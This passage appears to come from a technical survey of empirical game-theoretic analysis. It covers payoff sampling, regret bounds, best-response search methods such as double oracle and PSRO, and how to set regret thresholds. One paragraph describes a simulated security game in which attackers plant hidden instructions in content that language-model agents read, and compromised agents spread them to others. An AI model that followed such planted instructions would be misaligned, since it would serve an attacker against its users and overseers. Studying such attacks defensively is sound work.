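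The analyst starts by simulating each policy once. The analyst then finds the deviation with the highest estimated gain plus margin, because that deviation could still have the largest gain. Next, the analyst adds a run to the policy that would shrink this deviation's margin most, which is the one with the largest ratio of weight to runs so far. The analyst repeats these two steps until the total margin, counting both sides, is at most *W*.

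In the earlier example of a mixed target, bidders offer 0.3 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 otherwise. The gain from always offering 0.3 is a fifth of the difference between the two policies' payoffs, so an error in either payoff changes the estimated gain by only a fifth as much. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 30 across runs, then 1,000 runs of each policy give the gain a standard error of 0.27. Estimating the best deviation's payoff and the mixture's payoff from separate sets of runs would lose this advantage. Jecmen and colleagues tried that simpler approach, and it needed many more runs.

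The method isn't meant to identify the best deviation. When two deviations are almost equally good, finding the better one could take a huge number of runs, but the regret is almost the same either way.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on 20 policies with payoffs of 0 or 1, and it gave narrower intervals than every alternative they tried, including equal sampling. They then applied it to two published equilibria of a stock-market simulator, where it needed fewer runs than the alternatives to reach an interval width of 0.1. But the simulator's payoffs had extreme outliers, so they first replaced everything above the 75th percentile with 1 and everything below the 25th with 0. The resulting interval applies to regret in these altered payoffs, and a policy that profits from rare, very large wins could have a much higher regret in actual money.

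Their analysis excludes pure targets, but the same allocation rule makes sense for those too. The gain is then the deviation's payoff minus the target's, both with weight 1, so each new run goes to whichever of the two has had fewer runs.

### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

Lanier and colleagues deal with two-player security games in which the lists of attacker and defender policies keep growing, because a training procedure adds a new policy to each list in every round. Each addition creates a new row and column of payoffs to estimate. Their method, *Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling*, simulates a few entries of the table, each pairing one defender policy with one attacker policy, and predicts the others. It works as follows:

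1. Describe each policy by numbers that need no simulation of the game, such as the average and spread of its actions in 32 fixed test situations.
2. Train three small neural networks on all the entries simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds. Each network gets a different random resample of the data. Their average prediction fills the missing entries, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.
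3. Draw 32 plausible versions of the table, each with a random 80% of the policies and with the missing payoffs varied according to their uncertainty. Solve each version for an equilibrium, and average the probability that each policy receives.
4. Score each missing entry by multiplying the defender policy's probability, the attacker policy's probability and the uncertainty. Simulate the entry with the highest score, but 15% of the time pick one at random instead.

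An entry whose policies have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and whose uncertainty is 0.1 scores 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.05 each and the uncertainty is 0.5, the score is 0.00125, although the prediction is much less reliable. Lanier and colleagues blend the averaged probabilities with a small equal share for every policy, so that a policy isn't ignored just because the early estimates gave it no weight.

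The random choices guard against misleading descriptions, since two attacks can behave identically in all 32 test situations and differ everywhere else. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that uses only the descriptions and past results can miss a highly profitable attack if it leaves any part of the table unsimulated.

#### Which errors matter

The previous section described how their bound weights payoff errors by the opponent's probabilities. They also show that the direction of an error matters. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the estimated minus the true defender payoff when the defender uses policy $i$ and the attacker uses $j$, and $p$ and $q$ for the two players' mixtures. If the profile is an exact equilibrium of the estimated table, the defender's true regret is at most

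$$\max_i \Big(-\sum_j \Delta_{ij}\, q_j\Big) + \sum_{i,j} p_i\, \Delta_{ij}\, q_j .$$

The first term is large when the table understates a deviation's payoff, and the second is large when the table overstates the defender's current payoff. Overstating a deviation's payoff can cause a false alarm, but it can't make regret look smaller than it is.

To calculate a profile's regret, the analyst needs each of the defender's policies against every policy the attacker uses, and each of the attacker's policies against every policy the defender uses. Let $n_D$ and $n_A$ be the numbers of available policies, and $s_D$ and $s_A$ the numbers with positive probability. The number of entries is

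$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A ,$$

where the last term removes the entries counted twice. With 20 policies each and three in use on each side, this is 60 + 60 − 9 = 111 of the 400 entries. For a pure profile it is 39. Errors in the other entries can't affect the regret of this profile, however large they are, although they can affect which profile the analyst ends up with when searching for an equilibrium.

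This also gives an upper limit on regret, called a certificate, that the analyst can calculate without knowing the true payoffs. The analyst simulates every pair of policies that the profile uses and assumes that each missing entry gives the deviator the maximum possible payoff. The limit is the largest gain under this assumption, plus an allowance for sampling error.

#### How well it works

In the main experiment, the lists grew from three to 14 policies per side over twelve rounds, and each method could simulate 5% of the table per round. One game had payoffs that depended simply on a hidden quality of each policy. The other was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average regret of the final profile in the full game of 21 policies per side:

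| Method | Total runs | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random entries, flat fill | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Every entry simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Predicting the missing entries accounted for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and the score accounted for the other 38%. In Colonel Blotto, simulating every entry still gave a significantly better result. Progressive sampling did badly because its schedule starts at 294 runs per entry, far more than this budget allows. It did about as well as the new method when given a hundred times the runs needed to simulate a fixed table once.

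Minimum-regret-first search is still better when there is no history to learn from. In the first round of the hidden-quality game, its regret was 0.180, against 0.262 for the new method. Lanier and colleagues also report that it does better on fixed lists of policies at low budgets. When they replaced the policy descriptions with random numbers, the two methods nearly tied, at 0.053 for minimum-regret-first search and 0.060 for the new method.

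They also built a simulated network of language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, to make it pursue the attacker's goals while still finishing its normal task. A compromised agent can pass the instructions on. The defender can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate agents, but audits are unreliable. The attacker can't see resets and has to probe to find out which agents are still compromised.

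Each side had seven policies, and every method started with the results for six policies per side, which left 13 entries of the payoff table missing. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling reached the lowest regret after simulating one of them. Without its score, it needed four, and its regret was about 21,100, 18,800 and 15,700 payoff units after the first three. Minimum-regret-first search and random sampling had to simulate most of the missing entries. Progressive sampling could not simulate any within the budget, so its regret stayed at 197,000.

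These figures cover only the seven policies on each side. The neural networks predicted less accurately than a flat average in this game, so Lanier and colleagues used a simpler model that gives each policy a row or column effect. In a third security simulator, where noise exceeded the differences between payoffs, all methods that simulated any entries did about equally well.

Certifying a profile takes many more runs than finding a good one. In the hidden-quality game, four runs per entry guaranteed only that regret was below about 0.94, though the true regret was about 0.02. Lowering that bound to 0.10 would take 101 runs for each of the 80 entries that matter, or 8,080 in total. Lowering it to 0.05 would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table at four runs per entry.

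### Which runs to buy for a fixed target

To test a fixed target, the tester needs payoffs only for the target and for profiles one deviation away from it, so there is no need to estimate equilibria. The first runs should go to the target and the deviations most likely to succeed, such as known cheats. If a deviation beats the target by clearly more than the threshold, the design fails and the tester can skip the rest, unless the designer wants to know the full regret. Otherwise the tester gives every remaining deviation a small batch of runs, drops those that clearly fall short using bounds corrected for repeated checking, and uses the remaining runs on deviations that could still exceed the threshold.

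The target should get more runs than any single deviation because its payoff enters every comparison. With *k* deviations left and equal noise, giving the target √*k* times as many runs as each deviation yields the most precise estimates of the gains for a given total number of runs. With nine deviations and 1,200 runs left, the target gets 300 runs and each deviation gets 100, which makes the variance of each estimated gain 20% lower than an equal split would. This assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply with shared random seeds.

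The methods support different statements about the target, all of them limited to the policies on the list:

| Method | What the tester can state |
|---|---|
| Minimum-regret-first search | Regret is at least the largest gain found, and equals it once every deviation is in the table. This holds only if payoffs are exact. |
| Progressive sampling | With the chosen confidence, the error in each payoff is within its bound, so the target's regret is within a known distance of the estimate. |
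| Bandit sampling | With the chosen confidence, regret lies in an interval of width *W*. This requires a valid figure for the noise. |
| Optimistic certificate | With the chosen confidence, regret is no higher than the certified limit. |

For a pure target, the certificate is of little use until the tester has simulated every deviation, because the tester must assume that any unsimulated deviation earns the maximum payoff.

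If the target fails and the designer wants a replacement, payoffs far from the target start to matter. Minimum-regret-first search is then a good way to continue, because it can start from the profiles the tester has already simulated.

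## Searching for deviations that are not in the table

Adding policies to the list can raise a profile's regret but never lower it, and the proof is short. Write $g_i(p) = u_i(p,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)$ for player $i$'s gain from switching to policy $p$. If $X_i$ is the current list and $Y_i$ is a longer list that contains it, every gain available in $X_i$ is also available in $Y_i$, so

$$\max_{p \in X_i} g_i(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in Y_i} g_i(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in S_i} g_i(p).$$

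The inequalities still hold after taking the largest value over all players, so regret over any list is a lower bound on regret in the base game, where player $i$ can use any policy in $S_i$.

To raise this bound, the tester runs a *best-response search*, which looks for the policy with the highest payoff against a fixed profile. The search takes the simulator, the target profile, the player who may deviate, a set of policies to search and a limit on the number of simulation runs. It returns one policy and an estimate of its payoff. A perfect search would give the player's exact regret. Real searches fall short, usually by an amount the tester can't measure.

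### Ways to search

Each method can miss a profitable deviation in the backup game with audits in two months out of ten. Suppose an operator can keep any fraction *f* of its partner's files, each audit checks one file at random, and a failed check costs 15. The operator then earns 12 − 2*f* − 3(1 − *f*) = 9 + *f* a month. If it also uses fetching, described earlier, to copy files back for an audit at a cost of 5 for a full set, it earns 12 − 2*f* − 0.2 × 5(1 − *f*) = 11 − *f*.

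| Fraction kept | Earnings without fetching | Earnings with fetching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 11 |

The designed policy is to keep everything and not fetch. As before, the best deviation is to keep nothing and fetch, so the designed policy has a regret of 1.

In a *parameter grid*, the analyst lists a few values for each setting and simulates every combination against the target. Eleven values of *f*, with fetching on or off, make 22 policies, and the best deviation is one of them. Larger grids quickly become impractical, since six settings with ten values each make a million policies. A grid can also miss a peak between two of its points, but the analyst can limit the possible error by knowing how fast payoffs can change. Here the payoff changes by at most 1 as *f* goes from 0 to 1, and no fraction is more than 0.05 from a grid point,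 so the grid misses at most 0.05. This gives an upper bound on regret only for the settings in the grid. For example, a grid over *f* alone, which leaves out fetching, would give a regret of zero.

*Local search* starts from one policy, changes one setting slightly, and keeps the change if the payoff rises. It can handle many settings because it never simulates all the combinations. But if it starts from the designed policy, keeping a little less lowers the payoff to 9.9, and switching on fetching leaves it at 10 because there is nothing to fetch. The search therefore returns that policy, even though making both changes together raises the payoff. The analyst can restart the search from random policies or let it change two settings at once.

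*Genetic search* keeps a population of policies, simulates each against the target, discards the worst and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the rest. Combining a policy that keeps half the files without fetching with one that keeps everything and fetches could produce one that keeps half and fetches, which earns 10.5. But the first of these policies earns only 9.5, less than the target, so the search may discard it before combining them. Populations can also become uniform early, after which combining policies produces nothing new. Wellman and colleagues trace the use of this method to a group led by Steve Phelps, which in 2006 searched for bidding policies that did well against the equilibrium of an empirical game.

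*Reinforcement learning* doesn't need a list of settings. The analyst fixes the other players at the target, and the learner chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. Over many simulated games, it shifts towards choices that led to higher payoffs. If the simulator includes notice of audits and allows copying, the learner could discover fetching without anyone suggesting it. But an operator who starts deleting files pays fines until it also learns to fetch, so the learner may go back to storing, just as local search does. It also can't find policies that depend on information missing from its observations. For example, a learner that sees only the current month can't learn to wait for two clean audits before cheating.

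Players in different roles need separate searches. In *Liar's Poker*, a bluffing game, a player's position can affect how much it gains, so *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate learner for each position while the other players used a fixed policy.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

When there is no target, or the target has failed, analysts can use best-response search to build the list of policies itself. *Double oracle*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 for two-player games, works as follows:

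1. Start with a short list of policies for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, search the full set of policies for a best response to the other's strategy in that equilibrium.
4. If neither player gains, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, follow this loop in a small game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The table shows what a player using the row policy earns against an opponent using the column policy, with the policies renamed X, Y and Z.

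| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both players start with X. The best response to X is Z, which earns 3. When the list contains X and Z, the equilibrium is for both players to use Z. The best response to Z is Y, which earns 2. With all three policies on the list, both players use Y in equilibrium, and no deviation gains anything.

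Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite and the searches are exact. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that it may have to add every policy first, and that in some games it takes exponentially many rounds.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, extends this loop to games too large for exact searches. It uses approximate best responses, usually from reinforcement learning, and estimates payoffs by simulation. The analyst can also search against a profile other than the current equilibrium, which helps because a policy that is best against one equilibrium of a short list may do badly against everything else. One variant gives every listed policy some minimum probability, so that the learner trains against all of them.

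The policies the loop finds depend on the profile it searches against. In the game above, suppose the list contains X and Z and the loop searches against an equal mixture of the two. Z earns 1.5 and Y earns 1.05, so the search returns Z, which is already on the list. At the same stage, the search against the equilibrium found Y.

PSRO still performs poorly in some games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared it with six other learning methods on five board and dice games with hidden information. PSRO did badly in three games, and in a fourth, several configurations found exact equilibria with some random seeds but failed with others. Simpler methods, in which a single policy learns by playing itself, did better. The comparison covers only the original version of PSRO and stops at 10 million steps of training.

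Weak searches also affect how best to run the loop. When *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) deliberately perturbed the best responses in three games, a version that gave full weight to its early responses did worse than one that discounted them.

### How testing a fixed target differs

A tester with a fixed target always searches for deviations from that target. If the design has both players using Y in the game above, one exact search per player shows whether either can gain by deviating. If the design has both using X, one search finds Z, with a gain of 3, and the design fails. The tester doesn't have to work out what would happen after a player switched to Z.

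Testing a fixed target takes only two searches, one for each player. Two-player PSRO that starts with one policy per player takes 40 searches over 20 rounds and fills a table with 21 × 21 = 441 profiles. With the same number of searches, the tester can run each of the two searches against a fixed target 20 times with different random seeds.

Searching for deviations against a mixture of other opponents can help PSRO, but it gives the wrong answer in a stability test, because regret is defined against the designed policy. A deviation that earns slightly less against many opponents may earn much more against that policy.

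Policies left over from earlier PSRO runs take little compute to try as deviations, but they can't replace a search for deviations against the target profile. Wang and colleagues pooled the policies from several runs and measured regret against the pool. In a small game where they could compute exact best responses, profiles with high true regret often looked stable against the pool. One method's profiles had lower measured regret than another's but higher true regret.

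If the target fails, PSRO or one of its variants can help find a replacement. A later section gives a network protocol example in which the search takes compliance into account.

### Stability on a growing list

A symmetric game with four policies per player shows how misleading a short list of policies can be. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Against A1 | Against A2 | Against A3 | Against A4 |
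|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the policies in numerical order and finds the equilibrium each time:

| Policies on the list | Equilibrium of the list | Regret on the list | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both use A1 | 0 | 3 |
| A1, A2 | Both use A2 | 0 | 4 |
| A1, A2, A3 | Both use A3 | 0 | 5 |
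| All four | Both use A4 | 0 | 0 |

Each equilibrium is stable against the policies on its own list, but until A4 is added, each is less stable in the full game than the one before. An analyst who stopped after three policies would report zero regret for a profile where a player could gain 5 by deviating, which is more than its current payoff of 3.

The true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0 are for four different profiles, so they don't contradict the proof at the start of the section, which is about a single profile. If the target profile is both players using A1, its regret over the four lists is 0, 1, 2 and 3, rising with each addition as the proof requires.

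Wang and colleagues recommend scoring a list by the lowest regret, measured in the full game, of any profile the list allows. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman proposed this measure in 2010. The score can't rise as the list grows, because a longer list only adds profiles to choose from. Here it is 3 for the first three lists and then 0. Calculating it takes a best-response search for every profile considered, so it is usually practical only in small games.

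The order in which double oracle adds policies depends on the searcher. The best response to A1 is A4, so an exact search would add A4 first and finish. A weaker searcher that accepts any improvement could return A2, then A3. If it could never produce A4, it would find nothing better than A3 and stop. The policies it had already added would not be evidence that A3 was safe from profitable deviations.

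### How far learned best responses fall short

In some games, the tester can compute the best response exactly and compare it with what a learner finds. Because the other players' policies are fixed, the tester can work backwards from the deviator's last decisions. At each point, the tester works out how likely each hidden situation is, given what the deviator has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this for games with 6 to 27 million distinct decision points in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core machine. The software needs the full rules of the game, so a simulator that only returns payoffs isn't enough.

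*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tests a method that combines search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the method's estimates converged to the exact values. In larger games, where no exact values were available, it learned to beat an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for teaching programs to play board games.

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. It studies two bidders competing to take over a company whose value neither knows, though each receives one or more noisy signals of it. The study measures *exploitability*, the average of the two players' regrets, so the regret of the profile is between one and two times this figure. Naboulsi mixed equilibrium policies with random bidding in various proportions to get policies with a known weakness, then used PPO, a reinforcement-learning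 algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, to search for the best response to each mixture.

| Auction | Exact exploitability | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, first game | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| One signal, first game | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| One signal, first game | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| One signal, second game | 0.05 | 0.039 |
| Three signals, second game | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| Three signals, second game | 0.184 | 0.157 |
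| Three signals, second game | 0.05 | 0.028 |

The learner found nearly all of the large weaknesses but only about half of the smallest ones in the table. Its estimate of 0.903 is slightly above the exact value because of sampling noise. More signals made the search harder. Naboulsi puts the smallest weakness the learner measures reliably at about 0.04 with one signal and about 0.10 with three.

Naboulsi then applied the method to an auction with eight signals, which has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible histories, far too many to compute exploitability exactly. The learner's estimates were 0.999 for random bidding, 0.071 for a naive bidder that ignores the *winner's curse* (the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the value), and 0.000 for the trained policies. Naboulsi interprets the last figure as exploitability below about 0.04. The three-signal results suggest a more cautious limit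 of about 0.10, and nobody can check how much further that limit moves with eight signals. The 0.071 for the naive bidder may also be too low. Naboulsi does describe the eight-signal result as an extrapolation and a lower bound.

#### The same learner with a different way of writing bids

In electricity markets, a generator submits a price for each block of power it could supply, and the prices have to rise from block to block. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) used PPO to learn ten-block bids against a rival with fixed bids. Against this rival, the market price could take only ten values, so the best possible profit could be computed.

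The four versions of the learner differed only in how they turned the network's output into a valid bid. Three let the network produce any prices and then repaired them by sorting them, raising those that were too low, or moving to the nearest valid set. These ended 31% to 33% below the optimum. Sorting, for example, turns many different outputs into the same bid, so the learner can't attribute the profit to a particular output. The fourth version produced only positive price steps, which always add up to a valid bid, and ended about 3% below the optimum. Four different learning algorithms using this method ended between 3.5% and 6.3% below the optimum, so the choice of algorithm mattered far less than the way of producing valid bids.

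The three poor learners were all making steady profits by the end of training. A tester who didn't know the exact optimum could easily have taken their levelled-off curves as evidence that they had found the best response.

The electricity study then tested ten generators on a model power grid by freezing nine of them and retraining the tenth, for each generator in turn. The largest gain was 1.27%, and the study recorded a gain of zero for six of the ten. In those six cases, the retrained policy earned less than the original. Generator 4, for example, earned 143,990 before retraining and 140,142 after, a drop of 2.7%. These losses show that the searches failed, not that the generators can't gain by deviating, as the study concludes. A successful search would at least have matched the original policy, so the search for generator 4 fell at least 2.7% short of the best available policy, more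 than twice the largest gain the study found.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a deviation whose gain exceeds the tolerance, and the gain holds up on fresh runs, the policy is not an approximate equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a PPO opponent against each of several fixed policies in a two-player contest. The opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them, so none of those policies could be close to an equilibrium.

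Failing to find a profitable deviation is weaker evidence than finding one. Bighashdel and colleagues report the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for a profile that survives a search, glossed as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". Surviving a stronger searcher is better evidence that the profile is an equilibrium.

In Liar's Poker, the learners in *Beyond Reasoning* earned about 1.0 a round against an early version of the designed policy and about 0.25 against later versions, out of a maximum of 2. The designed policy had probably improved, but the scores alone can't rule out that the learners were worse at finding the weaknesses that remained.

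#### Planted weaknesses

The tester can measure the searcher's strength by planting a flaw of known value and seeing how much of that value the search finds. Suppose the tester makes the simulated auditor waive a cheat's fine with probability *w* if the operator reports a disk failure. A cheat who always reports a failure then earns 9 + 3*w* a month, a gain of 3*w* − 1 over the designed policy. With *w* = 1 the gain is 2, so a search that finds a policy earning 11.6 has found 80% of the available gain. Lowering *w* shrinks the gain, to 0.2 at *w* = 0.4, for example. The tester can keep lowering it until the search starts to miss the flaw, which shows the smallest gain the search finds reliably.

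When flaws differ in size, the share of the possible winnings that the learner wins is a more useful measure than the amount. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) measures this share in small poker games by calculating exactly what a perfect opponent could win from each weak player and dividing the learner's winnings by that figure. For example, a perfect opponent wins one big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand from a player who always folds.

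If the search reliably reaches at least a fraction *r* of the best possible payoff, and the best payoff it finds against the target is *F*, the true best payoff is at most *F*/*r*. Suppose the designed policy earns 10 and the search finds nothing better than 9.8. With *r* = 0.97, the best deviation earns at most 10.10, so the regret is at most 0.10. With *r* = 0.69, as for the worse learners in the electricity market, the best deviation could earn as much as 14.2, a regret of 4.2. This calculation assumes that payoffs are positive and that the search does as well against the target as it did in the tests.

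That second assumption is the weak point of the method. Mixing in random bids, as Naboulsi did, creates mistakes in nearly every situation, so a learner encounters them constantly. The fetching trick in the backup game benefits the operator only if it makes two changes together, and a learner that finds every random mistake could still miss it. The tester should therefore plant flaws that resemble the cheats that would be hardest to find, including some that benefit the cheater only after several steps. The search should also run without hints about the flaw, because the tester won't have any when testing the real design.

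#### Several seeds, budgets and methods

Reinforcement learning and genetic search involve chance, so the same search can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. If a single search finds a deviation with probability *q*, then *n* independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.2, ten searches miss it about 11% of the time and twenty miss it about 1%. With *q* = 0.01, ten searches still miss it 90% of the time. Planting known flaws in a policy and counting how often a search finds them helps to estimate *q*.

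At least one search should start from the designed policy, to prevent the search from ending with a worse policy, as happened in the electricity study. Others should start from random policies, because a search that starts from the designed policy can get stuck there.

The tester should also repeat the search with a larger budget. If doubling the training time raises the gain, the search hasn't finished. Naboulsi doubled the training time and used a larger network, but the estimates for random bidding and the naive bidder didn't change. This makes it less likely that the learner was too small, though the learner had already found both of these weaknesses.

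Using several learning methods guards against the failure of any one of them. To measure exploitability, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained three kinds of learner and took the best result. PPO and a greedy learner each reached at least 97% of the gain found by the third, REINFORCE, in two environments and at least 94% in another. Further training changed the results by less than 1%. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the learners were close to the optimum. In the electricity market, three learners agreed to within about two percentage points, yet all were more than 30% below the optimum. Searches that use the same actions and observations can miss the same deviations, so at least one should represent policies differently.

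#### Re-estimating the winner

Selection bias also inflates the estimated gain of the best policy from many searches, so the tester should report its gain from fresh runs. Similarly, when Rudolph and colleagues tuned their learning methods, they tried 50 configurations of each with three seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds.

The fresh runs also need random events that the learner hasn't trained on. If every training run in the backup game used the same sequence of audits, a learner could memorise the months without audits and cheat only then. Eight months in ten have no audit, and it would earn 12 instead of 10 in each of them, so it would appear to gain 1.6 a month on average. That gain would disappear in a new sequence, and real operators can't see the schedule. The final comparison can still use the same seeds for the target and the deviation, provided those seeds are new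 to the learner.

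## Choosing a regret threshold and reaching a verdict

A good search nearly always finds a deviation that gains something. In the five-bidder auction, a bidder who switches from 0.3 to 0.5 gains 1.6 on earnings of 37.6. The regret threshold τ determines whether such a gain is large enough to reject the design, and the tester should fix τ before seeing any results.

### What sets the threshold

A player may not switch policies for a small gain, because switching takes effort and carries risk. *FlightPath* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that streams live video by having viewers pass pieces of it to one another. It assumes that viewers will cheat only if they gain more than 10% by doing so, because a cheat has to write a new program or install someone else's, which may be buggy or malicious. The design deliberately allows gains of up to 10%, because earlier systems that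 were exact equilibria made users send garbage data to balance the traffic and could not let them join or leave midway. With the looser standard, 98% of the more than 500 viewers in a test received every packet of an hour-long video.

The cost of switching falls sharply once somebody publishes a cheat. Li and colleagues mention KaZaA Lite, a hacked version of a file-sharing program that exaggerated its users' contributions to get them better service. In the backup game with audits one month in ten, cheating gains 0.5 a month. If writing the cheating software costs 60 and an operator expects to use it for two years, the cost is 2.5 a month and cheating isn't worthwhile. If the software is free to download and costs 6 to install, the cost is 0.25 a month and cheating is worthwhile. The tester should usually base τ on the cost of installing a ready-made cheat. If the simulator already charges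 deviators for their software, τ shouldn't include that cost again.

Some gains are too small to notice. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a nearly unbeatable strategy for a two-player form of poker and needed a standard for "nearly". They imagined an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so they set the threshold at about

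$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.001$$

big blinds a game. If the weakness is smaller than this, the strategy has at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing ahead even after that lifetime of play. Theirs had a weakness of 0.000986.

By the same arithmetic, a lone cheat in the backup game would need about 218 months, or 18 years, to be fairly sure from its own earnings that cheating pays. But an operator who knows how often audits happen can calculate the gain in a minute. This argument for a higher τ therefore fails if participants can learn about the gain without trying the deviation.

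The threshold should also reflect how much a deviation harms others. In the five-bidder auction, when one bidder switches to 0.5, the others' earnings fall to 32.0 each, and a second bidder who then switches earns 36.3, a gain of 4.3. A tester with a threshold of 2 would pass this design, although a single deviation more than doubles what the other bidders gain by switching. FlightPath keeps streaming well when 10% of its users are malicious, so its designers can use a higher threshold. Testers can measure the harm by simulating the target with a few participants using the best deviation, then recording what the others earn and what the next one would gain by switching too.

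Finally, the estimates have to be precise enough for the chosen τ. With 1,000 simulated months, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from cheating extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so the tester can't reliably tell a gain of 0.3 from one of 0.2. If operators would act on a gain of 0.1, the tester needs more runs, because raising τ to fit the runs already done would change the question being tested.

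Simulator errors also affect the choice of τ. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that an analyst who is unsure of the payoffs and doesn't want to miss any equilibrium of the real game should look for approximate equilibria of the model. If each simulated payoff could be off by up to 0.2, an exact equilibrium of the real system could have a regret of up to 0.4 in the simulator. A tester who sets τ at 0.4 to allow for this could also pass a design whose real regret is 0.8.

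### Absolute, relative and per-role thresholds

An absolute threshold is in the units of the payoff, such as 0.5 a month. A relative threshold is a fraction of what the participant earns by complying, such as one tenth in FlightPath. Relative thresholds make it easier to compare systems with different units, but they depend on costs and benefits that are the same whether or not the participant complies. For example, if every backup operator also pays 9 a month in rent, its earnings from complying fall from 10 to 1. Cheating still gains it 0.5, but that is now 50% of its earnings from complying instead of 5%.

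A relative threshold can be too lenient when the service is very valuable. In FlightPath's model, a viewer's payoff is the value of the stream, reduced by any interruptions, minus the cost of the data the viewer uploads. Suppose an uninterrupted stream is worth 11 times the cost of uploading. The payoff is then 10 times that cost, so a viewer who found a way to upload nothing without losing quality would increase their payoff by exactly a tenth. With a threshold of a tenth, the tester would pass a design that allowed complete freeloading. An absolute threshold is better if the tester knows roughly what switching strategies costs.

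Roles often need different thresholds. In the routing study, Wellman and colleagues used one absolute threshold for each network, between 20 and 100, while payoffs generally exceeded 100,000 in two of the roles and a million in the other two. Those thresholds were tiny relative to every role's payoffs, but a larger one could be trivial for one role and important for another. The cost of switching relative to the gain also differs. Writing the cheating software costs 2.5 a month, which deterred the single operator, but a company with fifty storage nodes that gains 0.5 on each makes 25 a month by cheating. With per-role thresholds, the design fails if any role's regret exceeds that role's threshold.

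Modest changes in τ can reverse a verdict. In the five-bidder auction, bidding 0.3 fails at τ = 1 and passes at τ = 2. In *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014) ran tests of 1,000 candidate equilibria each on a simulated credit network whose payoffs spanned about 100 units. According to the full data, 96 of the candidates were approximate equilibria at a threshold of 0.05, 642 at 0.2, and 910 at 0.5. A tester should therefore always report the regret itself, so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

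### Low regret can be far from equilibrium

A profile can have very low regret and still be very different from every exact equilibrium. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose they play 100 rounds and the designed policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both follow it, each earns 3 a round, or 300 in total. Defecting in any round but the last gains 2 at once and then loses at least 2 in the next round, when the other player retaliates. The other player can't retaliate after the last round, so the best deviation is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 302. The regret is 2, or 0.02 a round.

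In every exact Nash equilibrium of this game, however, both players defect in all 100 rounds. Suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and take the last round in which a player might cooperate. After that round both players always defect and earn 1 a round. If that player defected in that round instead, it would gain at least 1 immediately. By continuing to defect, it would earn at least 1 in every later round, whatever the other player did. The deviation is profitable, so the original strategies weren't an equilibrium. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the same is true of all correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through private signals.

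Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a 0.02-Nash equilibrium with average payoffs of 3, while the exact equilibria give 1. Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* made this kind of gap well known with a model of firms that choose how much to produce over many periods. In the model, firms that settle for nearly best responses can sustain a cartel for any given time, provided the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms. With many firms and a short lifetime, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive one.

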